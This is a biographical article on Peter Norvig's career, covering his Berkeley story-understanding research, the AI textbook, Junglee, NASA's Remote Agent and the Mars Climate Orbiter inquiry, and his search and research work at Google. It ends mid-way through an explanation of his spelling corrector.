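# Peter Norvig: his career from Berkeley to NASA, Google and Stanford

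## Research on language understanding and the AI textbook, 1974–1996

Peter Norvig, born in 1956, is an American computer scientist who co-wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the most widely used textbook on artificial intelligence (AI). He has also headed a computing division at NASA, directed search quality and then research at Google, and taught at Stanford University, where he joined the Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) in 2021. The dates below come from the résumé on Norvig's website.

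| Years | Organisation | Post or degree |
|---|---|---|
| 1974–1978 | Brown University | B.S., applied mathematics |
| 1978–1980 | Higher Order Software | Member of technical staff |
| 1980–1985 | University of California, Berkeley | Ph.D., computer science |
| 1985–1986 | University of Southern California | Assistant professor |
| 1986–1991 | University of California, Berkeley | Research faculty |
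| 1991–1994 | Sun Microsystems Labs | Senior scientist |
| 1994–1996 | Harlequin | Chief designer |
| 1996–1998 | Junglee | Chief scientist |
| 1998–2001 | NASA Ames Research Center | Division chief, Computational Sciences |
| 2001 onwards | Google | Director of research; earlier search quality and machine learning |
| 2010–2021 | Stanford University | Instructor (2010–2011), visiting scholar (2016–2021) |
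| 2021 onwards | Stanford HAI | Distinguished Education Fellow |

### Two ways to give a computer knowledge

Norvig's career spans a change in natural language processing, the work of getting computers to analyse, interpret or produce human language. When he started, many researchers relied on hand-coded knowledge, meaning facts and rules about the world that people write into a program. Statistical models, the alternative, assign probabilities to outcomes based on data.

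Norvig began his research on language understanding with hand-coded knowledge rather than statistical models. Both approaches can be used to resolve ambiguity. In "John ate spaghetti with a fork", for example, "with" introduces a tool, but in "John ate spaghetti with pesto" it introduces a sauce. A programmer can hand-code the facts that a fork is a tool for eating, that pesto is a sauce and that sauces go with foods, then add a rule for choosing between readings. A statistical model instead uses counts from a large body of text of how often "fork" appears with "eat" and with "spaghetti" to pick the likelier reading. It can handle whatever its data cover, while a hand-coded program cannot handle anything that nobody entered. However, people can trace the hand-coded program's answer to particular facts, whereas the statistical model gives only a likelihood.

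### From Brown to Berkeley

After his applied mathematics degree at Brown, Norvig worked for two years at the company Higher Order Software and then began a doctorate at Berkeley. His adviser was Robert Wilensky, who had written a program for understanding stories. Sources disagree about when Norvig finished. His résumé lists the doctorate as 1980–1985, but the thesis is dated 25 November 1986, and biographies such as the one on the podcast AI and You also give 1986. He had probably left for the University of Southern California before he completed the thesis, since he thanks that university's computer science department in the acknowledgements for its support.

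Norvig's thesis, *A Unified Theory of Inference for Text Understanding* (1986), examines how a program might work out what a text leaves unsaid, a topic Wilensky suggested. His main example comes from a book of fairy tales. A boy named Chang lives with his widowed mother in a poor fishing village on an island near China. Every day he sets off with his net, hoping to catch some fish "which they could sell" to buy bread. Readers infer without noticing that the villagers fish in the sea around the island, that the net is a fishing net, and that "they" means Chang and his mother rather than the fish, although the text states none of this.

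Norvig defined an inference as something a reader comes to believe from reading a text, did not believe before, and does not find stated there. This definition is far too broad, because it includes inferences that don't help anyone follow the story, such as that Chang must have had a grandmother and that she must have had a pancreas. He therefore aimed only at what he called proper inferences, which are plausible, easy and relevant. People make easy inferences without conscious effort, and relevant ones connect things the text mentions.

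Earlier story-understanding programs each dealt with one kind of knowledge. SAM, from Yale, used scripts, stored outlines of routine events such as a restaurant meal. Wilensky's PAM followed characters' goals and plans. Each time researchers took up a new kind of knowledge, they wrote a new algorithm and lost the old program's abilities. Norvig wrote in *Inference In Text Understanding*, a 1987 conference paper, that "the researchers gained experience, but the programs did not."

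### How marker passing works

FAUSTUS, the program Norvig wrote for the thesis, had one general algorithm and kept all its knowledge, whether of goals, restaurants or fishing, in a single network. The network held 990 concepts and 2,643 links, all hand-coded in KODIAK, a notation that Norvig, Wilensky and others developed at Berkeley. FAUSTUS found connections by marker passing, which involves spreading marks through the linked concepts and looking for short paths between two of them.

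Suppose a sentence mentions an island and fishing. One marker moves from the particular island in the story to the general concept "island". That concept has a slot for whatever surrounds an island, which the network restricts to bodies of water, so the marker moves on to "body of water". Another marker moves from the fishing in the story to the general concept "fishing", then to the slot for its location, and then also to "body of water". When the two markers collide there, FAUSTUS infers that the same body of water surrounds the island and is where the fishing happens.

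The program checks only the kinds of link the markers crossed, which Norvig called the shape of the path, and has no rule about islands or fish. *Marker Passing as a Weak Method for Text Inferencing* (1989), his fullest account, gives the shape of both halves of this path as I–D\*–S–C–D\*. I means "is an instance of", D "is a kind of", S "has a slot" and C "whatever fills the slot must be a", and an asterisk means zero or more links of that kind. Norvig named this shape "elaboration". A path that only climbs from an instance to more general concepts, I–D\*, is a "ref" path. He defined three other shapes. Six combinations of path halves lead to an inference, and FAUSTUS ignores all other collisions.

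| Type of inference | Path halves that meet | What FAUSTUS adds | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double elaboration | Elaboration and elaboration | A new thing that links two others | The sea around the island is where the village fishes |
| Elaboration | Elaboration and ref | A relation between two things already present | Having a bicycle is a precondition of giving it away |
| Reference resolution | Ref and ref | Two expressions mean the same thing | "It" is the bicycle |
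| Concretion | Elaboration and filler | A more specific category | Cutting grass is mowing a lawn |
| Relation concretion | Elaboration and filler | A more specific relation | "With Frank" means in Frank's company |
| View application | Constraint and view | One concept understood as another | The Red Sox "killed" the Yankees, so they beat them soundly |

Other researchers had used marker passing before Norvig. In his thesis, he named a program by Eugene Charniak of Brown University as the closest work to his own. In *A Neat Theory of Marker Passing*, Charniak treated the paths as the backbones of logical proofs. Norvig contributed a fixed list of path shapes, each with a type of inference attached.

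Without some limit, the markers would spread through the whole network. Most programs of this kind gave each marker a supply of energy that ran down as it travelled. In 1989 Norvig replaced energy with a record of how much of a valid shape the marker had completed, and the marker stopped when no outgoing link could continue a valid shape. Markers from almost everywhere met at very general concepts such as "thing", so FAUSTUS ignored most kinds of collision there but still allowed those used to work out what a pronoun refers to.

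A collision between markers only suggests an inference. FAUSTUS lists the suggestions and evaluates them after the markers have stopped. A three-sentence text from the 1989 paper illustrates this: "Bill had a bicycle. John wanted it. He gave it to him."

The first sentence produces no suggestions, and the second produces two. Markers from "it" and from the bicycle meet at "inanimate object", and FAUSTUS accepts the suggestion that "it" refers to the bicycle. Markers also connect John's wanting with Bill's having, since wanting something can lead to having it. FAUSTUS rejects that suggestion because John, not Bill, would have to end up with the bicycle.

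"He gave it to him" is harder because either pronoun could refer to Bill or John. FAUSTUS postpones the pronouns and first handles the suggestions that have no competing alternatives. It accepts that Bill's having the bicycle was a precondition of the giving, and that the giving results in a new state of possession that satisfies John's wish. In the network, the giver has the object before a gift and the recipient has it afterwards, so "he" must be Bill and "him" must be John. Over the whole text, the markers reached 279 concepts and collided 233 times, but only 11 collisions led to suggestions, of which FAUSTUS accepted seven. Norvig had to add one definition, for "bicycle", to the network to process the story.

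That last detail is the best evidence for his claim that new subject matter required new facts but no new algorithm. The same procedure also avoided a known weakness of scripts. When FAUSTUS read that John walked past a restaurant, it did not conclude that he ordered, ate and paid. Sometimes the results surprised Norvig. Given a text in which "the president" discussed Nicaragua, the program inferred that he was the president of Nicaragua, a reasonable inference without the information that the reader lives in the United States.

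### What the method could not do

Norvig listed many of the faults himself. FAUSTUS made as many inferences as it could, whether or not they amounted to an explanation. PAM could connect a woman's hunger to her picking up the Michelin guide through a chain of seven inferences, but FAUSTUS would not search for such a chain because it did not identify events that needed explaining. It never withdrew an inference, so it failed on stories that led readers to expect one thing and then revealed the opposite. KODIAK could not distinguish between everybody in a room knowing the same two languages and each person knowing two languages, possibly different ones. FAUSTUS also took its input from a separate parser, and when the parser failed, Norvig wrote the representation of the sentence by hand.

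The evidence is thin in another respect. In the 1989 paper Norvig called his result a "proof-by-example", and it consists of short texts with the program's output, with no score on stories he had not prepared for. FRUMP, an earlier and shallower script program, had at least faced stories straight from a news wire, and it correctly summarised over half of those that fell under scripts it had. Norvig also acknowledged that the difficulty of understanding text had not gone away but had moved from the algorithm into the network. A thousand or so concepts were enough for a few very short stories. Open-ended text would need vastly more, and people would have to write all of it. (Much later he would say that language models had succeeded where his generation expected to need a theory of thinking.)

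Norvig next criticized how programs choose between interpretations. FAUSTUS had no common scale for comparing different kinds of evidence, but newer programs did. In 1990, he and Wilensky examined these newer programs in *A Critical Evaluation of Commensurable Abduction Models for Semantic Interpretation*. Abduction means reasoning to the best available explanation, and "commensurable" refers to the common scale, which was a cost in some programs and a probability in others. Norvig and Wilensky thought such a scale desirable but doubted that a single number was enough to choose between interpretations.

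They tried the cost-based approach on the sentence "The box is in the pen." By their reconstruction, leaving "pen" uninterpreted has a cost of 23, while correctly interpreting it as a fenced enclosure has a cost of 20.80, a difference of less than 10 per cent. Charniak and his colleague Robert Goldman, who developed the probability-based model, proposed raising the assumed chance that two things in a story are the same thing, because stories are more coherent than life. But if John and Mary each pick a whole number from one to ten, the chance that they pick the same one is a tenth, even in a story.

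Norvig and Wilensky also objected to these programs' goal of finding the single best-scoring interpretation. The search takes exponential time, and a hearer who finds that interpretation has still failed if the speaker meant something else. They imagined a driver near an intersection who hears a traffic officer say "don't – stop". A program that picks whichever reading scores slightly better may cause a crash, while a prudent driver notices the ambiguity and seeks more information. They suggested extending the probability model so that it could also support decisions. Norvig's textbook would take a similar view of AI.

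### Industry and the Lisp book

After a year at the University of Southern California, Norvig returned to Berkeley in 1986 as research faculty. Over the next five years he published on ambiguity and word meaning, including a study of the verb "take" with the linguist George Lakoff, and increasingly on programming technique. He moved to industry in 1991 as a senior scientist at Sun Microsystems' laboratories, and in 1994 he became chief designer at Harlequin, a software company.

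Norvig published *Paradigms of Artificial Intelligence Programming* in 1992, while working at Sun. It teaches AI programming through case studies in Common Lisp, the language in which he had written FAUSTUS. In 1993 he published an overview of a workshop on probabilistic approaches to natural language. His co-authors included Charniak and Goldman, whose model he had criticised three years earlier.

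### *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*

Norvig wrote the textbook with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. The AI textbooks of 1990 were "subpar", according to the notes to a podcast episode with Norvig from the Foresight Institute, a technology non-profit. Russell and Norvig wrote their replacement after Norvig had left for Sun. In a talk that the institute summarised on its website, Norvig said that the main enemy in software engineering is complexity, while in AI it is uncertainty. The book's key points were reasoning under uncertainty and interacting with an environment.

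The idea that holds the subject together in the book is the agent, a system that perceives its surroundings and acts on them. Norvig gave a paper on this way of teaching AI in 1994, a year before the first edition. Search, logic, learning and language processing all become means by which an agent chooses what to do. Under uncertainty, the agent weights the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each action, and takes the action with the highest total:

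expected utility of an action = sum over outcomes of (probability of the outcome given the action × utility of the outcome)

Suppose a delivery robot can use a short corridor, which takes 5 minutes if clear and 20 if blocked, or a long one, which always takes 9. If the chance of a blockage is 40 per cent, the short corridor takes 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 20 = 11 minutes on average, so the long one is the better choice for saving time. FAUSTUS did not weigh probabilities and consequences in this way, but accepted a suggestion unless something contradicted it.

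New editions followed in 2002, 2009 and 2020. The fourth gives much more space to deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on data. Norvig said in the Foresight talk that the hard part of AI is now deciding what to optimise, rather than the algorithms, and that ethics, fairness, privacy and autonomous weapons had become more prominent in the field. A course that used to be an elective had become a requirement, which changed the mix of students, and the authors streamlined the text for them.

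AI and You reports that the textbook is used at more than 1,500 universities in 135 countries. Russell and Norvig keep a list of adopting schools on the book's website, so the count is partly their own. But Five Books, a book recommendation site, also reports that the textbook is among the top-ranked AI textbooks in the Open Syllabus Project, which collects university reading lists.

A fifth edition is on hold. Norvig told the software company Cloudera's podcast that textbooks once stayed relevant for years and that there is now "too much going on, too fast". In an interview with Ksenia Se of the newsletter Turing Post, published on 3 October 2026, he explained that Russell did not want to revise the book before he had a full grasp of deep learning. Norvig himself favoured a subscription version with runnable code and regular updates. He said the publisher could not offer that format.

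## Junglee and NASA Ames, 1996–2001

Norvig became chief scientist of Junglee, a start-up in Sunnyvale, California, in 1996, the year it opened. Junglee's software extracted facts that web pages stated outright, such as prices or job titles, and put them in a form that people could search. This required far less understanding of a text than FAUSTUS, which was meant to infer what a writer had left unsaid.

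### One query across many websites

Junglee sold a virtual database, software that let a user query many websites as if they were one database. A database keeps its records in tables, with a row for each item and a column for each property, so a user can write a query, usually in SQL (Structured Query Language), to find every row that meets some condition. Web pages hold the same kinds of facts, but mixed with headings and advertising, and each site arranges them differently. Junglee's *Technology Overview* gives the example of a search for marketing jobs within 50 miles of San Francisco, in an area where the median rent is under $1,000. Job adverts don't usually give local rents, so the software combined the adverts with other tables, such as census data.

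Norvig presented the technology with Anand Rajaraman in a four-page article, *Virtual database technology* (1998). Rajaraman was also one of the inventors on Junglee's patent, *Method and apparatus for structuring the querying and interpretation of semistructured information* (1998). In the patented method, a program called a wrapper extracts facts from a site's pages as table rows. A mapper then converts them to a vocabulary shared by all the sites. Another layer distributes a single query across the sources and combines the answers. Database researchers such as Florescu, Levy and Mendelzon called such a layer a mediator.

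A slide titled *Junglee Architecture* shows wrappers between a virtual database server and three bookshops: Amazon, Barnes & Noble and Powell's Books. Suppose a shopper wants the cheapest copy of one book from three such shops. The server passes the query to the three wrappers. Each wrapper submits the title to its own shop's search form, fetches the page that comes back and picks out the price. The first wrapper has to skip a list price that appears beside the real one. The results go into one table, and the server adds each shop's delivery charge from a second table. With invented prices, the result might be:

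| Shop | Text on the page | Extracted price | Delivery | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | List $40.00, our price $30.00 | $30.00 | $4.00 | $34.00 |
| B | USD 31.50 | $31.50 | $2.00 | $33.50 |
| C | Hardcover, $29 | $29.00 | $6.00 | $35.00 |

Shop C has the lowest price, but shop B is cheapest once delivery is included. The shopper types one query and never sees the three different pages.

Ashish Gupta, another of the patent's inventors, listed some of the ways shopping queries differ from ordinary database work in *Some Data Integration and Database Issues in E-Commerce (and World Peace)* (2000). Shoppers look for things "like" what they typed rather than equal to it, they want ranked results, and the system may have to work with incomplete answers. Wrappers depend on each site's layout, which its owner can change at any time. Junglee warned users of a demonstration built from September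 1996 data that some links might no longer work because the sites had changed.

It is hard to tell how much of this Norvig designed. He is not one of the four inventors named on the patent. In a December 1996 press release, Junglee said four Stanford computer scientists led its development team, and the technology grew out of the founders' doctoral research. The clearest record of Norvig's part is his article with Rajaraman.

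The Washington Post Company was an early customer and investor, and its recruitment site, CareerPost, began using the software in January 1997. By August 1998 Junglee's shopping guide covered more than 15 million items, according to Amazon's *Innovators PlanetAll and Junglee to Enrich Customers' E-Commerce Experience* (1998). That announcement put the combined price of Junglee and PlanetAll, an online address book, at about $280 million in Amazon equity. The Los Angeles Times, in *Will Buy Two Firms to Build Web Commerce*, gave Junglee's share as $180 million. In its *Form 8-K* (1998), a filing with the US financial regulator, Amazon agreed to issue about 1.6 million shares for Junglee, worth about $176 million at the closing price on the day of the announcement. Amazon completed the purchase on 12 August 1998. It was paying mainly for Junglee's prospects, since the company had lost $4.2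 million in 1997 on revenue of $1.2 million.

### Remote Agent

In 1998 Norvig moved to NASA's Ames Research Center in California to head its Computational Sciences Division. The division had about 200 staff, who worked on autonomy and robotics, automated software engineering, data analysis, neuroengineering, collaborative systems and simulation to support decisions. The post made him "NASA's senior computer scientist", according to the Computer History Museum's *Dr. Peter Norvig*.

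Biographies connect Norvig with Remote Agent more often than with any other project from this period. This software planned and controlled the Deep Space 1 spacecraft during an experiment in May 1999. Ground controllers normally send a spacecraft a long list of timed commands, but with Remote Agent they could send goals instead. According to *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000), the experiment's plan had only two goals: spend an hour a day working out the spacecraft's orbit, and run its ion engine for at most 12 hours.

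The planner, one of Remote Agent's three main parts, turned goals into a schedule. Deep Space 1 photographed asteroids to work out its orbit, so the planner got a list of suitable asteroids from the navigation software and added a task for photographing them. Its model of the spacecraft required the camera to point at whatever it photographed, so the planner added a turn if the spacecraft was facing the wrong way. It built up the plan by adding constraints like this one, and went back to try another option when a choice didn't work.

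The executive carried out the plan by breaking each task into commands and checking that they had the intended effect. If the plan required a device to stay on for an hour and the device went off after ten minutes, the executive switched it back on.

The third part, Livingstone, diagnosed faults. It had a model of how each component behaved when working and when broken in various ways, and searched for a combination of these states consistent with the commands sent and the sensor readings received. This let it reason about parts that no sensor measured directly. In one simulated failure, an error in the spacecraft's orientation implied that one of two thruster valves had stuck shut. Livingstone could not determine which, but it could recommend a change of control mode that would compensate for either.

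Like FAUSTUS, Remote Agent combined general algorithms with hand-coded knowledge. For a new mission, engineers would write new models of the spacecraft but keep the algorithms. The team wrote it in Common Lisp, using a product from Norvig's former employer Harlequin. They had to fit it into 32 megabytes of memory on a 20 MHz processor.

### The experiment on Deep Space 1

The team had planned a 12-hour trial followed by a six-day one. But in March 1999 the Deep Space 1 project limited engine use to about 12 hours, to keep the spacecraft on course to reach an asteroid in July, and did not want the software to switch off the camera. So the team prepared a two-day version. A spacecraft fault unrelated to the experiment then used up more of the available time, and the project agreed to skip the 12-hour trial.

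Nayak, Bernard and colleagues (1999) reported in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* that Remote Agent took control on the morning of Monday 17 May. Its planner produced a correct first plan, but by a different route from the one it had taken on the ground. The team later traced this to a file of asteroid goals that differed from the one used in testing. When a simulated fault left the camera stuck on, Remote Agent made a new plan that allowed for it.

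At about 7 a.m. on Tuesday, the team noticed that Remote Agent had not turned off the ion engine when it should have. Two parts of the executive were running at the same time, and each was waiting for a signal from the other. The code did not protect certain steps from interruption, so the outcome depended on which part reached them first. The wrong part had never reached them first in about 3,000 runs on the ground, according to *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999), a press release from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), the NASA centre in Pasadena that managed the mission.

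The team stopped the experiment with an estimated 70 per cent of its objectives met. Overnight, they wrote a repair and a six-hour scenario to cover the rest. The project accepted the scenario but refused the repair, because nobody had tested it enough and the fault was unlikely to recur in six hours. On Friday, Remote Agent correctly handled three more simulated failures: an electronics unit that needed resetting, a faulty sensor and a stuck thruster. Another real problem arose when other software failed to confirm a change in the engine's state. Remote Agent correctly halted the engine's start-up, but its record of the spacecraft's state no longer matched reality, which turned out to be harmless.

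The team considered all its objectives met. The objectives were to demonstrate specific abilities, such as making a new plan after a failure, and the experiment did so over about 35 hours with faults the team had chosen. It gave little evidence of how reliable the software would be on a long mission, and the engine fault showed how much testing could miss. Still, Remote Agent shared NASA's 1999 Software of the Year award, as McHale reported in a trade magazine.

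### Who made Remote Agent

When HAI announced Norvig's fellowship in 2021, it wrote that at Ames "his team created autonomous software that was the first to command a spacecraft". The dates don't support "created" if it implies that Norvig directed the work from the start. Engineers from JPL and AI researchers from both centres began a prototype in May 1995, when Norvig was still at Harlequin, and he was at Junglee for most of the development that followed. According to Bernard and colleagues, the team developed the planner, executive and diagnosis software between December 1995 and April 1997. By April 1998 the experiment was running on the type of processor used in flight.

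The Remote Agent team came from both Ames and JPL. The two technical accounts of the experiment have the same 13 authors, eight based at Ames and five at JPL, and Norvig is not one of them. In its press release, JPL credited Ames with writing much of the code. Norvig led the Ames division when Remote Agent flew. His résumé lists no paper on it, but does list a 2000 commentary on automated planning for spacecraft.

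Remote Agent was new because it planned its own actions to meet general goals. It has been called the "first to command a spacecraft," but Bernard and colleagues pointed out that conventional software for handling faults and controlling orientation already issued commands without waiting for instructions from the ground.

### The loss of Mars Climate Orbiter

NASA lost a different spacecraft, Mars Climate Orbiter, on 23 September 1999. The orbiter was meant to study Martian weather and relay signals from Mars Polar Lander, which was due to land that December. NASA set up an investigation board in October, and Norvig was one of nine members who signed its first report. The others were mostly managers and specialists in navigation, propulsion or safety, and he was the only one whose title referred to computing. The board published its findings jointly, so his own contribution is unknown.

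NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) traced the loss to a mistake in units. Sunlight pushed unevenly on the orbiter's single solar array, and spinning wheels inside the spacecraft absorbed the resulting rotation. Small thrusters fired from time to time so that the wheels could slow down. Each firing also changed the orbiter's path slightly, which the navigators accounted for using a file of each firing's impulse (force multiplied by duration). The file was supposed to be in newton-seconds, but the software that produced it used pound-force seconds. One pound-force is 4.45 newtons, so the navigation software underestimated the effect of every firing by that factor.

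The size of the error is easier to see for a single firing. Dividing impulse by mass gives the change in speed, and the orbiter had a mass of 629 kilograms at launch. For an impulse of one pound-force second:

actual change in speed = 4.45 newton-seconds ÷ 629 kg = 7.1 millimetres per second

calculated change in speed = 1 newton-second ÷ 629 kg = 1.6 millimetres per second

The missing 5.5 millimetres per second would carry a spacecraft almost half a kilometre off its predicted path in a day, ignoring gravity and later corrections. The firings also happened 10 to 14 times more often than the navigators had expected. Engineers had planned to turn the orbiter over every day, which would have cancelled out the push from sunlight, but they dropped the plan without telling the navigators.

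As the orbiter neared Mars, the navigators' estimates of its closest approach fell:

| Estimate | Lowest altitude |
|---|---|
| Target for the last course correction | 226 km |
| Week before arrival | 150–170 km |
| About an hour before arrival | As low as 110 km |
| Calculated afterwards with the correct units | 57 km |

The board put the lowest altitude the orbiter could survive at 80 km.

The board looked for causes beyond the wrong units, because projects usually catch such mistakes. It listed eight contributing causes, most of them management failures. JPL's navigators had joined shortly before launch, had not taken part in the design reviews or ground software testing, and knew too little about the spacecraft. The same organisation was running three Mars missions, and one navigator and a team leader handled the orbiter. Staff lacked training, and nobody appeared to have tested the ground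 software from end to end.

The mission team had several chances to catch the error. Format errors made the impulse files unusable for the first four months, but within a week of starting to use them in April 1999, the navigators could see that something was wrong. They discussed it by email rather than through the formal system for reporting problems. Radio tracking could not measure the thrusters' effect directly because they pushed mostly at right angles to the line between the orbiter and Earth. The orbiter's own computer used the correct units and routinely sent its results to Earth, but the navigators did not learn this until long after launch. Shortly before arrival, staff discussed an emergency manoeuvre to raise the orbiter's path, but they had not prepared for one and did not attempt it.

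Much of the board's advice concerned Mars Polar Lander, which was still on its way. NASA lost the lander too, on 3 December. The board's second report, published by NASA (2000) on 13 March, examined project management across the agency. The orbiter's mission had followed NASA's "Faster, Better, Cheaper" approach, which was meant to encourage innovation and reduce costs.

Norvig's résumé also lists him as a co-author of a wider review of the Mars programme, led by Tom Young and published the following day (Mars Program Independent Assessment Team, 2000). In its summary, the team described the onboard autonomy tested on Deep Space 1 as "space proven", which was generous given that it had operated for about 35 hours. Norvig had a stake in that judgment because he headed the Ames division credited with the software. NASA awarded him its Exceptional Achievement Medal in 2001, the year he left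 for Google.

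## Google search and research, 2001–2021

Norvig left NASA for Google in 2001, ran search quality there until the middle of the decade and then became a director of research. Sources differ slightly on the dates. Edge, a website that publishes scientists' essays, lists him in search quality from 2002 to 2005 and in research from 2005. Greene (2007), in *Q&A*, dates the search job from Norvig's arrival in 2001, while Norvig told McGovern and Eaton for *AI Profiles* (2016) that he managed the core search team from 2002 to 2006. He joined Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) in 2021, but his résumé lists no end date for his Google post.

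### How Google tested changes to search

Norvig's group was responsible for the algorithms that ranked the pages matching a query, so it needed a way to tell whether a new version was better than the old one. This is easy for queries like "stanford university", where the user wants one particular website. But "diabetes pregnancy" has no single right answer, as Anand Rajaraman, Norvig's co-author from Junglee, pointed out in a blog post quoted by Schmoller (2008).

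Norvig told Greene that Google used several kinds of evidence to judge its search results. It tracked clicks, assuming that a user who clicked the top result and then stopped had probably found the right page, while one who kept scrolling and retyping the query had not. It also trained contractors to recognise spam and had them rate the results of randomly chosen queries. Staff watched people search in the laboratory and at home. Norvig considered the contractors' ratings the most trustworthy evidence, but Google could not afford to collect them on the same scale as clicks.

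Google relied on ratings rather than clicks to evaluate its ranking algorithms, according to *How Google Measures Search Quality* (2008), a post on the blog The Noisy Channel. The post summarizes what Rajaraman had learned from Norvig. Clicks can miss good pages that rank low, because few people see them. If the best page about diabetes in pregnancy were on the fourth page of results, hardly anyone would click on it.

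Google did not publish its scoring method, but a standard measure called average precision shows how ratings can be used to compare two rankings. For each relevant page, it calculates the share of results up to and including that page that are relevant, then averages those shares. If raters judge two of three pages relevant, an old algorithm that puts them second and third scores (1/2 + 2/3) ÷ 2 = 0.58, while a new one that puts them first and third scores (1/1 + 2/3) ÷ 2 = 0.83. Repeating this over many queries shows whether the change helps in general.

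Google also tested changes on live traffic, according to Search Engine Land's *The Human Side To Google*. These accounts date from 2007 and 2008, after Norvig had left the search post, so the details may have been different during his time there.

Norvig thought that a team whose experiments always succeeded was wasting them. He wanted an experiment to be like a coin flip, as he put it in an interview quoted in *If you do experiments and you're always right* (2010). Information theory supports him. If a test has two possible outcomes, one with probability p, the average information it gives is:

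information in bits = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

A test with two equally likely results gives one bit of information, but a test whose result the team is already 90 per cent sure of gives only about 0.47 bits.

In 2008, shortly before Google researchers published the best-known argument for learning from data, people still wrote the company's search ranking formula by hand. Linden (2008), in *Machines versus humans at Google*, drew attention to this "big surprise" in another of Rajaraman's posts. Norvig suggested that the experts who had built the formula believed they could beat a model learned from data, and that the search team worried a learned model might fail catastrophically on queries unlike its training examples.

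### Research close to products

As a director of research, Norvig oversaw about 100 computer scientists in 2007, according to Greene. He said their main allegiance was to the product they were working on. *Google's Hybrid Approach to Research* (Spector, Norvig and Petrov, 2012) explained why Google worked this way. In many companies, a research laboratory builds a prototype and hands it to engineers, who may find it unusable or not want it. Google's researchers usually wrote production code, or something close to it, from the start. Often the same team explored an idea, built the software and helped to run the service.

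Spector and colleagues described five ways in which this happened:

| Route | Example |
|---|---|
| A product team solves a new problem and so produces research | MapReduce, a system for processing data on many machines |
| The research group builds and runs a product | Google Translate, Voice Search |
| The research group develops a technique for an existing product | Audio and video fingerprinting for YouTube |
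| Researchers and engineers work on a project together | Choosing which advertisements to show |
| An engineering project moves to the research group | YouTube recommendations |

Researchers gained real users, large computing resources and quick evidence of whether an idea worked. But Spector and colleagues acknowledged that researchers so close to daily product work could get drawn into it and miss developments elsewhere. They also acknowledged that the arrangement favoured small improvements, and compared it to hill climbing, a search method that always moves upwards from its current position and so can stop at the top of a low hill when a higher one lies across a valley. Google tried to compensate by inviting visiting academics and backing a few more radical projects, including its driverless cars.

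Critics also complained that Google published too little. Its output had risen from 13 papers in 2003 to 279 in 2011, but Spector and colleagues accepted that its researchers wrote fewer papers because they had other ways to make a difference. Their article does not show that the hybrid model works better than a separate laboratory, because they chose the examples from their own organisation and did not compare it with other companies.

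Accounts of Norvig's career credit him with building Google's teams in machine translation, speech recognition and computer vision. There is good evidence that he managed this work, at least for translation, which Greene lists among the projects he oversaw. IrishCentral's *Top Google boss Peter Norvig says speech recognition, video content* goes further and calls him "the man behind" Google Search and the leader of the team that created Translate. Nothing suggests that he designed these systems himself. Spector and colleagues cite a paper by four other people for the translation work and one by eight others for Voice Search. They mention advances in computer vision without naming a team. Fernando Pereira also held Norvig's title of research director in 2009.

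Norvig described his role more modestly to McGovern and Eaton. He said that he had managed between two and 200 people at different times, and that with the larger groups he mostly explained the company's direction and introduced teams to the right collaborators. He reviewed code and tried out ideas, but did not write code that ended up in Google's products. He still did some research, and his résumé lists him as a co-author of a 2011 study of culture based on millions of digitised books and a 2017 paper on deep learning.

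### The case for data

In 2009 Halevy, Norvig and Pereira published *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, Norvig's best-known article from these years. The article argues against the kind of hand-coded knowledge he had used in his doctoral work. They argued that researchers should stop looking for a theory of language as elegant as the laws of physics, since even an incomplete grammar of English runs to more than 1,700 pages. They recommended collecting far more text and letting programs learn from it.

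"The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data" describes speech recognition and machine translation as the two biggest successes in natural-language machine learning. These tasks are harder than sorting documents by topic, but people already do them every day for their own reasons. The European Union translates its documents and broadcasters caption their programmes, which leaves researchers millions of examples of the input and the desired output. For tasks such as labelling parts of speech, researchers must pay experts to produce the examples, and the experts often disagree.

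With enough examples, a program can do well largely by memorising. The language models of the time stored counts of n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive words. To estimate how likely "fork" is after "with a", a model divides its count for "with a fork" by its count for "with a". The Brown Corpus, a collection of one million words, had excited Norvig as a student. In 2006 Google released counts from a trillion words of web text, which was full of errors and had no expert labels. Halevy, Norvig and Pereira thought the millionfold increase in size outweighed these faults, because so much text captures even rare usages.

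They cited a program by James Hays and Alexei Efros that removes an unwanted object from a photo and fills the hole with a piece of another photo. It worked poorly with thousands of photos to choose from, but the same algorithm worked well with millions.

Hand-coding, by contrast, becomes more expensive as the subject matter grows. Project Halo, an attempt to encode a chemistry textbook so that a program could reason about it, cost $10,000 per page. At that price, encoding the web's trillion pages would cost $10 quadrillion. Halevy and colleagues also doubted that website owners would solve the problem by labelling their data in standard formats, an idea known as the Semantic Web. A label can identify "HP" as a company, but a program still has to work out whether it means Hewlett-Packard or Helmerich & Payne. The researchers proposed having programs learn such meanings from the millions of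 tables already on the web. If two column headings rarely appear in the same table but tend to appear with the same other headings, as "price" and "cost" might, they probably mean the same thing.

The article is an argument rather than an experiment, and it gives most of its examples a sentence or two with few numbers. Its claim that simple models with a lot of data "invariably" beat elaborate models with less is strongly worded. The article also drew hostile responses, including a blog post titled "Unreasonable Hypocrisy", which The Noisy Channel's *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009) listed among the early reactions.

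The success of later language models supported the advice to learn from huge amounts of unlabelled text, but not the advice about what to learn. Halevy and colleagues had recommended relying on words and word combinations, and warned that abstract representations with no counterpart in language were hard to learn and tended to lose information. Today's models are complex and turn words into long lists of numbers, most of which have no name in any language.

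Some readers took the enthusiasm for data to mean that science no longer needed theories. In 2008 *Wired* magazine quoted Norvig as saying that people could increasingly succeed without models. In *All we want are the facts, ma'am*, Norvig denied having said it and called the statement silly. He argued that even if a coin lands heads 513 times in 1,000 flips, predicting the next flip depends on a theory that the future will resemble the past. Similarly, he wrote, a program that learns spelling correction from data still needs assumptions about how people misspell words.

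### A spelling corrector in half a page

Norvig had written such a program on a flight in 2007, after two friends, both accomplished engineers, told him they couldn't see how Google corrected spelling so well. Norvig (2007), in *How to Write a Spelling Corrector*, explains it as a toy version of what a search engine does. Given a typed word w, the program looks for the correction c with the highest probability of being what the writer meant, written P(c | w). Bayes' theorem gives:

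P(c | w) = P(c) × P(w | c) ÷ P(w)

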